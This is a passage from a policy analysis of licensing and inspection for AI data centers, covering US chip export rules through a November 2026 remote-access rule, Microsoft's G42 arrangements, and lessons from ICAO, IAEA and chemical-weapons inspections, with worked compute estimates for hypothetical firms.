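As a licensing system, this is more complete than anything in the Blueprint. It identifies the inspector, sets dates for the reports and allows the government to withdraw its approval. The customer reports also go further than Smith's checks, which he wanted only in certain instances. Birch has to report all its customers at the site to the government, not just those with sensitive uses.

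The reports would be little help in catching a dangerous training run, though. If Alder, the imaginary developer, starts a 96-day run at Birch's site on 1 January, the run finishes in early April. Birch's report for that half-year is due on 15 July, more than three months later. That is soon enough for officials checking for missing chips, but a safety regulator would need to know about the run in time to stop it.

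The bureau has only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad to make these visits, and they also have to check shipments of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2024 the bureau expected about ten applications from data centers, which a small staff could probably handle. The notice reused a standard estimate that each submission takes 29.4 minutes, which cannot be right for one that includes a full cybersecurity plan.

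The criteria later became more demanding. The regulations as of August 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, required an operator to have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence users, and to have either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. These conditions apply to the operator and its associates, and do not require anyone to test an AI model before it runs in the data center.

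### The Diffusion Rule and Microsoft's objection

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for buyers and destinations the government trusted. It also updated the validated data center program and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models.

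The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could receive chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could receive almost none. Every other country faced numerical limits. Each country's basic allowance through 2027 was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and it covered buyers who did not qualify for an exception or special status.

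A large American cloud company could get around the country limits by becoming a validated operator worldwide, but it then had to spread its chips in fixed proportions. It had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries together. No single country outside that group could have more than 7 percent. If Birch owned the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, this would allow:

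0.07 × 500,000 = 35,000 in the United Arab Emirates

0.25 × 500,000 = 125,000 in all the countries outside the allied group

Birch could therefore pass every security check in Abu Dhabi and still have to turn away customers there. The Blueprint has no such limit, so Smith's license would have let a qualified operator grow as large as it liked.

The control on weights was closer to Smith's model license, since it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed permission to send such a model's weights to many countries, but not to train it or release it at home. The control also didn't cover models whose weights were already public. Smith had complained in 2023 that moving weights across a border was trivial, and the control was the government's most direct attempt to make it harder.

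On 27 February 2025, Smith published a blog post urging the Trump administration to change the rule. He objected mainly to the numerical limits on the middle group, which included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. He argued that customers in those countries could not count on American companies for the computing they would need later, and would turn to Chinese suppliers. He wanted the government to remove the limits but keep security standards for the data centers that received the chips.

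This position fits the Blueprint fairly well. In 2023 Smith had offered to help enforce export controls and suggested making compliance with them a condition of the data center license, but he had never offered to limit how much computing Microsoft could sell. By February 2025 the new president had already revoked Biden's order on AI, so Smith could probably have asked for the whole rule to be dropped. Keeping the security standards was a real concession, although such standards cost Microsoft less than they cost a small competitor, and the limits he opposed were the part that would have reduced its sales.

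The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that industry and American allies had both protested. The administration promised a replacement, but the Commerce Department withdrew a draft from White House review in March 2026 without publishing it. For eighteen months, companies had to work with older controls and a rule that the government had neither repealed nor enforced.

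In the meantime the Bureau of Industry and Security began attaching customer checks to some of its licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how it reviews exports of certain chips to China. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized people from using them remotely. This requirement uses the term that Smith borrowed from banking, but it makes a buyer in China check its own users, which American officials will find hard to verify. The revision also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.

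### The rule of November 2026

Commerce issued the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while the government is still taking comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

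Under the main requirement, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau will decide each application on its merits.

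"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate the TPP of a chip, the bureau multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 completes about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer with 760 H100s is a fairly serious one, but it is nowhere near the frontier. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those chips would take a full year to complete:

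760 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half of what outsiders think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Alder's order for 30,000 chips in the earlier example is about 40 times the threshold. The low threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny computing to Chinese companies in general, since a company can do a lot with 760 chips without training a frontier model. But it also means operators will have to investigate many more customers than Egan and Heim wanted to check.

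Splitting an order between buildings does not necessarily avoid the license requirement. Suppose Birch rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Frankfurt and another 500 in Oslo. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. But Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads over a network as one. If Birch runs Frankfurt and Oslo that way, they supply 15.8 million TPP together, and the rental needs a license. A customer that rents 500 chips from each of two unconnected cloud companies would probably stay under the threshold at both.

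The rule also applies to chips that have already been imported. A data center might buy chips to serve German carmakers, then start renting them to a Chinese developer a year later. Once the developer's share passes the threshold, this counts as a new use, and the owner or operator needs a license even if someone else imported the chips. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server with little other American content.

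Data centers that were already serving such customers on a large scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects how little the government can do about chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal are "contestable", so some operators may challenge it.

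### Finding out who the customer is

An operator can comply only if it knows who its customers are and who owns them. Tang reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a listed country.

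The license requirement depends on what a company knows, and export law has long treated awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. If Birch rents 2,000 chips to a new Singapore firm with no website and a director in Shenzhen, it takes a legal risk by not asking who owns the firm. Unlike the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company, this requirement mainly makes operators identify larger customers with owners in restricted countries.

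Customers can still use front companies. The rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement remains illegal when it goes through a reseller, but it is harder to detect.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users. These can use as many chips as a language model, but the bureau does not think they pose the same threat to national security. To use the exemption, an operator will have to learn what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Operators normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so they would have to rely on what the customer tells them and on patterns of use.

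### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customers are. The government considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent company do not need this license, as long as the shipments are reported.

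The published accounts leave it a little unclear who must report. Stan writes that the American companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, reexporter or whoever transfers the chips must report. By Morrison Foerster's account, if Nvidia's distributor ships servers to Microsoft's data center in Malaysia, the distributor would file the report. Microsoft would file it when moving its own servers from one country to another.

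Either way, the exclusion helps Microsoft, which has built or announced data centers in all five countries. A Malaysian competitor that wants the same chips must apply for a license. If the bureau takes four months to decide, Microsoft can sign up customers that the competitor cannot yet serve. Chilson and Thierer's warning that licenses help established companies therefore fits this rule better than the Blueprint, which would have required Microsoft to get a license too.

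A reasonable security argument for treating American companies differently is that the US government can fine Microsoft, question its managers and demand its records in Washington, but cannot easily do any of this to a small firm in Johor. The exclusion covers only the license for the five countries, however. Microsoft still needs a license, like any other company, if its Malaysian site provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China.

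### What Microsoft now has to do

Microsoft has to look up the ultimate parent of any large customer at its overseas data centers. A firm with offices in London and a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Microsoft also has to add up what such customers use across its linked sites. Most of its sites may be linked, since a cloud company normally connects its data centers so that customers can move work between them. If the total is over the threshold, Microsoft must get a license by February 2027 or reduce the service.

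This is not a very heavy burden for a company that already does business with governments and banks. It resembles the customer check that Smith proposed in 2023. Microsoft could also avoid applying by keeping its Chinese customers below the threshold.

The new requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, not to chips that stay in the United States. It therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in an American data center, although older rules forbid Americans to help with certain weapons and military-intelligence work. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify this customer. According to Tang, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler to bring remote access under export controls has passed the House but not the Senate.

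The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method for linking sites. These will determine how many of its customers Microsoft has to investigate. Any comment from Microsoft would be worth comparing with what it filed in 2024.

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's experience in the United Arab Emirates shows how it behaves when a government sets conditions for entering a market. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese companies such as Huawei, and G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment. Smith joined G42's board, and the company agreed to run its applications on Azure.

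Microsoft and G42 announced a binding agreement along with the investment. They called it an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but the name is misleading because the two companies were the parties, not the two governments. The companies wrote that they had developed it "in close consultation" with both governments. They promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Smith later said the agreement's subjects included cybersecurity, the physical security of data centers, export controls and customer checks.

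Nearly everything in that list also appears in the Blueprint, and responsible AI at least touches on safety. But the companies have not published the agreement, and their public statements do not describe how often anyone inspects the data centers or mention any right for American officials to enter them. The agreement therefore cannot be cited as proof that Microsoft has accepted government inspectors.

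Smith gave the clearest account of enforcement in a May 2024 interview with Reuters. He said Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This makes Microsoft the inspector of a company that it partly owns, that buys its cloud services, and that has Microsoft's president on its board. Microsoft could lose future licenses after a leak to China, so it has good reason to take the job seriously. But it also has reasons not to look too hard, as Birch had when it owned part of Alder.

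The chip licenses gave the US government more direct control. In December 2024, Axios reported that Commerce had approved chips for a Microsoft-run data center in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes, people on the US government's list of restricted parties, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. These conditions apply to the building and the people in it, much like those for a validated data center. If Microsoft broke them, Commerce could penalize it in the United States.

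In November 2025 Smith gave the numbers. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft had received licenses that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the Emirates, and in September 2025 the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together that is:

21,500 + 60,400 = 81,900 A100 equivalents

An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's, so the total equals roughly 26,000 H100s. Smith wrote that the new licenses came with updated, stringent safeguards and that Microsoft had done substantial work to meet the government's conditions. Later that month, Commerce also authorized G42, a customer Microsoft was already monitoring, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips itself, subject to security and reporting requirements.

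These licenses are the best evidence that Microsoft will run data centers under detailed government conditions. The company applied for them, spent money to comply and then boasted about the safeguards. But it needed the licenses to bring the chips to Abu Dhabi at all, whereas Smith's domestic license would have added conditions to a business in Iowa that Microsoft could already run without permission. A company may happily accept conditions that come with new business and still resist them on business it already has.

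Under the November 2026 rule, Microsoft still needs a license to send chips to the Emirates. The rule restores the older license requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates, and its exclusion for American companies covers only the five added countries. The exclusion lets Microsoft send the same chips to Kuala Lumpur without a license, provided it files a report.

### Guarding against rivals and guarding against accidents

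Export licenses resemble the Blueprint mostly in how they work, and their purposes are different. Both give officials control through the data center, and both require the operator to secure the site and know its customers.

| Matter | Blueprint's data center license | Validated data center, 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety and security of highly capable models | Keep chips and computing from adversaries | Stop adversaries' companies from renting computing abroad |
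| Trigger | Hosting a highly capable model | Operator asks for easier access to chips | Supplying over 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries |
| Location | Home country | Countries where chips need a license, except embargoed ones | Overseas |
| Conditions | Security, customer checks in sensitive cases, ability to stop AI in critical infrastructure | Security plans, customer lists, limits on access | Investigation of customers' ownership, and any terms in the license |
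| Inspector | Not named | US officials, with assurances from the host government | US export officials |

Suppose Alder trains a model at Birch's approved site in the Emirates, and the model is very good at designing pathogens. Birch has met its export conditions because Alder is American, Birch has guarded the chips, and no Chinese company has used them. Export officials don't have to ask whether anyone tested the model. Under the Blueprint, Alder would have needed a license to deploy it, along with a risk assessment and outside testing.

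Suppose a Chinese hospital chain rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to read cancer scans. The model is small and unlikely to harm anyone except through a wrong diagnosis. The rented chips exceed the TPP threshold, so the data center needs a license to serve the chain. The Blueprint would not have covered the model because it is far from the frontier.

The bureau would say that it does care about dangerous AI, since it justified the November rule partly by the risk that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But it addresses that risk by controlling who has computing power, which makes sense against a hostile army but does nothing about mistakes by a friendly company. The security conditions do help against both rival governments and criminal gangs, either of which might be behind a theft of Alder's weights.

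A safety regulator could reuse much of the export control system. Birch's reports already cover its chips and its customers' use of them, and its staff have prepared for official visits. The regulator would need faster reports, the right to see test results, and officials who can evaluate models as well as customer lists. It would also need a new law to cover data centers in the United States, because export rules let American officials set conditions on a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi but not on the one near Des Moines.

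## Does accepting a national license mean accepting international inspection?

A company that opens its data centers to its own government's inspectors would not necessarily open them to international ones. The American officials who may visit a data center in Abu Dhabi work for Microsoft's own government, while international inspectors would answer to many governments, possibly including China's. In Microsoft's plans for cooperation between countries, each company answers to its home government.

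### What Microsoft proposed beyond the United States

In Brussels in June 2023, Smith proposed that the G7's voluntary code include safety brakes, licenses for highly capable models, and duties for the operators of AI data centers. Countries that signed would put these rules into their national systems, so national governments would still issue the licenses. Developers could "attest" that their systems met international standards, and other countries would accept the attestation. An attestation is the developer's own statement, and Smith did not propose that an international body check it.

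He went further in one sentence, writing that some high-risk AI "could require additional international regulatory agencies" modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body. He meant AI that runs critical infrastructure or could seriously harm people's rights, and he did not mention data centers. ICAO is also an odd model for international inspection, because it does not inspect airlines.

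In May 2024, Microsoft published a much fuller plan, *Global Governance*, which combines a long chapter of its own proposals with essays by outside experts on ICAO, the IAEA and other international bodies. Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, signed the foreword. The essays are useful, but any praise in them for nuclear inspectors is the expert's view and not Microsoft's position.

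In its own chapter, Microsoft wanted the AI safety institutes to agree on common safety and security standards. Britain, the United States and other countries were setting up these government bodies to test advanced models. Governments would require developers to give notice of highly capable models, and would tell each other where companies were building them. "Over time", as the standards matured, governments could also license compute providers. To get a license from the government of the country where it is based, a provider would have to check its customers and secure its sites.

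### Matching two records

Suppose Elm, the imaginary Canadian developer, wants to train a highly capable model on chips rented from Birch, the American cloud company. Both countries have joined the agreement, and the licensing stage has begun.

1. Elm tells the Canadian government about the run before it starts, and explains how it has assessed and reduced the risks.
2. Birch asks Elm for proof of that notice. It also asks for proof that Canada, or an outside assessor accredited by the safety institutes, has approved Elm under the common standards.
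3. Birch reports to the American government that Elm is using a very large amount of computing.
4. The two governments compare their records. Elm's notice in Ottawa should match Birch's report in Washington.

If Elm forges its proof, the American government will have a report from Birch but the Canadian government will have no matching notice, so both will know whom to question. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, American officials would have had only Birch's report.

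Matching works only if the countries use the same threshold. As Microsoft pointed out, the United States then required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵. A French developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Birch's chips would have to notify European officials, but Birch would not have to report the use to American officials. The developer's record would therefore have no match, even though the developer had followed the rules.

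A developer from a country outside the agreement could choose to notify a member country, presumably so that a provider like Birch would accept its order. If the developer trained the model at home instead, member countries might not find out about it.

The plan has a larger gap when both companies are in the same country. If Alder, an American developer, trains its model at Birch, both records go to the US government, and other countries learn only what it chooses to share. If the government wanted the model for its intelligence agencies and left it out of what it shared, Canada would have no way of knowing. Matching records is much less likely to catch a government lying to its partners than a developer lying to its government, and catching governments is the main reason to have international inspectors.

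### "Leakage of sensitive information"

Microsoft argued that leaving oversight to home governments would probably ease concerns that "many countries" have about "excessive regulatory inspection risking leakage of sensitive information".

The phrase could refer to visits by an international body, or to a dozen foreign regulators each examining the same developer. The word "excessive" also leaves room for some inspection, so the sentence does not rule out international inspectors. But Microsoft presented oversight by the home government as an advantage of its plan, and the plan does not assign any international body to visit data centers. A cloud company has its own reasons to fear leaks, since a customer whose secrets leak will probably move to a competitor, but Microsoft did not make that argument here.

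When Microsoft launched the report, it briefly described what it had learned from the expert on the IAEA. It mentioned the agency's monitoring of nuclear risks, its safety standards, its technical help to member states and the nuclear industry's late involvement. It did not mention inspections, the part of the agency's work that would matter most for a data center. But a launch post has to be short, and the report itself covers nuclear inspections at length, so readers can infer little from the omission.

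### Auditing governments instead of airlines

ICAO grew out of the Chicago Convention, a treaty signed in December 1944, and now has 193 member states. In their chapter of Microsoft's report, the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain how it works. Panels of experts draft safety standards, and a council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. Each country then writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own airlines. ICAO's auditors examine each country's laws and regulations, but not its airlines or airports, and publish what they find.

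Other countries can punish a country that falls short of ICAO standards, although ICAO itself cannot. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that Mexico was not meeting those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The restrictions lasted until September 2023, when the agency decided that Mexico had fixed the problems.

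An ICAO for AI would send its auditors to Washington, not Iowa. They would read the licensing law, ask how many qualified officials the agency had, and perhaps review how it had handled a few cases. Birch might never meet them, but a bad audit could still hurt it, because other countries might stop buying AI services from American data centers until Washington improved its oversight. Microsoft sells worldwide, so it would have a strong interest in a competent American regulator.

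### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA goes much further. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the chapter on it for Microsoft's report, calls its inspection system "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised". Countries declare what nuclear material they have, how much of it, and where it is. About 200 inspectors visit sites to check these declarations, and the agency also uses samples, seals, cameras and satellite images. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

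This system can catch a lying government, but it does not inspect all governments on the same terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspections compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons. The five official nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements with the agency. If the leading AI countries negotiated a similar treaty, they might exempt themselves. Inspectors would then visit data centers everywhere except where companies build most frontier models, and Microsoft could support the treaty without having to open the Iowa site to them. Findlay warns against dividing countries into permanent "haves" and "have nots" like this.

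The IAEA's compulsory inspections deal only with weapons. To prevent accidents, the agency relies on recommended standards, voluntary reports and advisory visits. Governments did not make safety inspections compulsory even after the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Blueprint's license was meant partly to prevent accidents, so anyone who cites the IAEA as a model for AI needs to specify whether they mean its weapons inspections or its safety work.

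Findlay also criticizes the agency for keeping the nuclear industry at a distance. Governments ran almost all of that industry in the 1950s, but private companies lead in AI, and he thinks these companies should take part in negotiations from the start. That would give Microsoft a say in how any inspections worked and a chance to weaken them.

### What happens at a chemical plant

Data centers resemble chemical plants in that private companies run most of them for ordinary commercial purposes and only some of their work could be dangerous. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit such plants, even when no one suspects the owner of wrongdoing.

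The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by risk into lists called schedules. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have limited commercial uses but could serve in weapons or help to make them. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, a country must declare every site that handles more than a certain amount of these chemicals in a year. For most of the more dangerous ones, the threshold is 100 kilograms for declaration and one tonne for inspection.

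The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies, describes what happens next at a Schedule 2 site:

1. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice. The treaty requires it to choose sites in a way that nobody can predict, and allows at most two routine visits a year to each. In Britain, these sites get one about every three or four years.
2. Two to four inspectors usually come, and government officials escort them throughout. The company first briefs them on the site and its work.
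3. The inspectors tour the plant, and may ask to see laboratories, stores, control rooms and disused buildings.
4. They compare the company's records with its declaration. By adding up what the site bought, made, used, sold and lost, they can tell whether any of the chemical is missing.
5. Within 96 hours they finish, unless both sides agree to an extension. They then have a day to write a report, and the company can point out errors and trade secrets in the draft.

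The company can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", which includes covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting only some of the inspectors into a sensitive room. It can also let them pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. Before the inspectors go home, British officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are not taking documents without the company's consent. The company still has to prove that it is following the rules, and according to the guide, routinely hiding things will make the inspectors suspicious. A British company that refuses them sufficient access can be prosecuted.

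Any member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. No country had done so when the British government wrote the guide. A similar power could matter a great deal for AI, because inspectors who routinely visit only declared data centers would not find a secret one. But experience with the chemical weapons treaty suggests that governments may be reluctant to use it.

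The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already inspects American companies' plants. Under 15 C.F.R. Part 716, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, leads and hosts these inspections and escorts the inspectors. If Congress ever wanted international inspections of data centers, the government would already have experience escorting foreign inspectors through private facilities.

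### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combined national licenses with international audits a few months after the Blueprint. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, as ICAO audits them, and not individual companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license three things:

- models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP;
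- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing; and
- data centers with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

Two of the authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked for Microsoft. The report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the authors' employers, so it cannot count as company policy. But like Microsoft's 2024 plan, it leaves governments to oversee their own companies. Trager and colleagues call the national regulator a "firewall" because it can check a developer's work without passing the details to an international body.

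Trager and colleagues worried that secrets could leak through the organization. Its staff could learn a developer's algorithms, data preparation methods, or training settings, and thieves could copy its files. Governments might also send people to work there to learn rivals' secrets, which they note is believed to have happened at the IAEA.

A plan to certify countries has stronger enforcement than Microsoft's. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Each country might have to write these bans into law to get a certificate. The bans would then take effect automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law.

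Money-laundering rules give some reason to think that pressure on countries can work. Both this plan and Microsoft's draw on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates countries and publicly lists those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself has declined. An AI organization could have the same problem, with more countries passing the right laws while the models became no safer.

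Trager and colleagues would also let a country ask the organization to monitor its companies directly. They expected this to appeal mostly to small countries that could not afford their own regulator. But a remark they quote from Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, applies to large countries too. He compared his agency to an elevator inspector, and doubted that people would trust the sign in the elevator as much if the building's owner had done the inspection. Canada might have the same doubt about an American official's report on an American data center.

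### One data center under two schemes

Suppose Birch has a data center in Iowa with 50,000 chips. For 96 days, Alder rents 30,000 of them to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Dogwood, Alder's rival, rents 12,000, and the US military rents the other 8,000. Microsoft did not describe how officials would check a licensed site, so the first column assumes they visit. The second column adapts the rules for a Schedule 2 chemical plant.

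| Matter | Microsoft-type scheme | Chemical-weapons-type scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | American officials | International inspectors with American escorts |
| Warning | Whatever American law requires | At least 48 hours |
| What they see | Security measures, customer checks, Alder's notice and proof of approval | The chips, and records of how much computing each customer used |
| What stays hidden | Whatever American law protects | Model weights, customers' code and the military's machines, if Birch can still show compliance |
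| What other governments learn | That Alder is training a highly capable model in the United States | What the United States declared, and whether the inspectors could confirm it |

U.S. law could give American officials access to almost anything at the site, so they could probably see more than international inspectors could. But a foreign government would learn less from an American inspection than from an international one, because it would have to rely on the U.S. government's account.

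The international inspectors could adapt the sums that they do at chemical plants. Birch's site has a fixed amount of chip time:

50,000 chips × 96 days = 4.8 million chip-days

Alder's run should account for 2.88 million of these, Dogwood's work for about 1.15 million and the military's for about 0.77 million. Suppose Birch's records are a little untidy and 5 percent of the total, or 240,000 chip-days, is missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, the missing time is worth:

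240,000 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a twelfth of Alder's run, so the gap is too small to hide a second run that large. Even rough bookkeeping would be enough to find very large training runs at a declared site.

The military's chips are harder to deal with. If Birch hides those machines under managed access, the inspectors have to take the American government's word for what they are doing. Over a year, they could complete:

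8,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The military could therefore train a model as large as Alder's every year in a part of the building that the inspectors never enter. If inspectors came only as often as they visit Schedule 2 sites in Britain, the military could finish three or four such models between visits. A chemical company that covers an unrelated machine is usually protecting a trade secret, but the covered machines at Birch's site could be doing what the treaty restricts.

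*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes fewer secrets. Birch could then let inspectors see all of its Iowa site. The military would still have its own chips elsewhere, and the countries would have to decide whether the treaty covered those chips.

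### From a license to an inspection

A license would make international inspection much easier to arrange because most of what the inspectors would need, such as chip lists, customer records and a security plan, would already exist. If the licensing rules also set a standard format for the records, inspectors could compare data centers in different countries without learning a new system at each one.

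There is also a legal argument that anyone who accepts a license accepts the government's power to set and change its terms. If the United States signed an AI treaty, Congress could require Birch to admit international inspectors as a condition of its license. Birch could lobby against the change, but if it lost, it would have to let them in or stop hosting frontier models.

This argument shows that Microsoft might one day have to admit international inspectors, but it does not show that Microsoft has agreed to. Congress could impose the same duty on a company that had fought licensing, or without creating licenses, just as chemical companies have to admit OPCW inspectors whether or not they support the treaty. Microsoft's support for licensing therefore adds little to the legal case for inspection.

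A company could also have good reasons to support national licensing but oppose international inspection. An American official who leaks Alder's secrets can be tried in American courts, but an international inspector may have left the country before anyone notices the leak. Under the OPCW treaty, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organization can waive an inspector's immunity in serious cases. But the treaty also exempts the organization itself from liability for its employees' breaches of confidentiality. If an AI treaty copied that rule, Alder could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and be unable to claim compensation from the inspecting body.

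Some of the inspectors might come from rival countries. The British government accepts each inspector from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons before that person takes part in an inspection in Britain. A similar rule would let the United States turn away Chinese citizens and China turn away Americans, leaving the work to inspectors from countries that both trusted. That would reduce the danger of spying but not remove it, since those inspectors could still take bribes and foreign hackers could still break into the inspection agency's computers.

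As a cloud company, Birch also has to protect its customers' secrets, whereas a chemical company mostly guards its own and can decide how much to reveal to satisfy inspectors. Dogwood may object to an inspector seeing how many chips it rents, because Alder could learn from that figure how large Dogwood's next model will be. A home-government license raises the same problem, but the information stays with one government.

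These objections concern Birch's business, but the American government has its own, mainly that inspectors might learn how far ahead or behind American developers are. It could refuse to let inspectors in even if Birch and all its customers were willing. Governments sometimes accept inspectors in return for something, and the IAEA offers its members help with nuclear power as part of such a bargain. The United States designs most of the best chips and hosts many of the leading developers, so it would have little use for technical help. Other countries would have to offer it something else, most likely the right to inspect data centers in China.

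### What better technology could change

At a nuclear plant, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations in a data center leave no physical traces that would distinguish them. The inspectors at Birch's site can count chips and chip-days. But if the treaty forbids training a model to design pathogens, or requires certain safety tests, they can't tell from those counts whether Alder has complied. They would have to see some of the work itself, which is what Alder most wants to hide.

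Researchers are trying to find ways for inspectors to check the work without seeing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods, arranged in six layers. One is a workload certificate, which is roughly a signed record of what a machine has computed. It relies on "secure boot", which lets a computer start only with approved software, so the computer's owner cannot easily substitute a program that signs false records. An inspector could then compare the certificates with Alder's declaration without the weights, data or code leaving the site.

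Certificates would help with two of the objections. If inspectors never saw Dogwood's code, Dogwood would have less reason to fear them, and a spy among them would have less to steal. Inspections might also be shorter, since a computer could check most of the certificates before anyone traveled to Iowa.

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes devices called Flexible Hardware Enabled Mechanisms, which would enforce rules agreed on by several countries and block forbidden computations. It suggests that the American government could pay Nvidia to help develop this technology. That might speed up the work, but China would be unlikely to trust a device designed by an American company under an American defense contract unless Chinese experts could take it apart. Certificates signed by a chip raise the same problem, because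 trusting them requires trusting the chip.

None of these methods is ready for inspectors to use now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists open research problems, and developers might try to pass the checks with false records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that some kinds of monitoring may need new chips, or a secure processor and a tamper-proof case added to old ones. Birch would have to modify 50,000 chips while customers were using them. Many of the methods also need substantial access to the data center, so inspectors would still have to visit, though their work there would change. Countries that want to verify an agreement soon will have to depend on simpler methods.

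Chip counts, power records and site visits are simple enough to use now. They work better for checking an agreement that limits the size of training runs than one that limits what a model may learn. A licensed data center would also be better prepared for these methods than for others.

### What Microsoft could do without a treaty

Microsoft cannot arrange international inspections by itself, but its opinion matters because the US government would probably ask the largest cloud companies whether inspections were practical before agreeing to any. If a company said that every inspection would endanger its customers' secrets, it could do a lot to prevent an agreement, even if it had supported national licensing for years.

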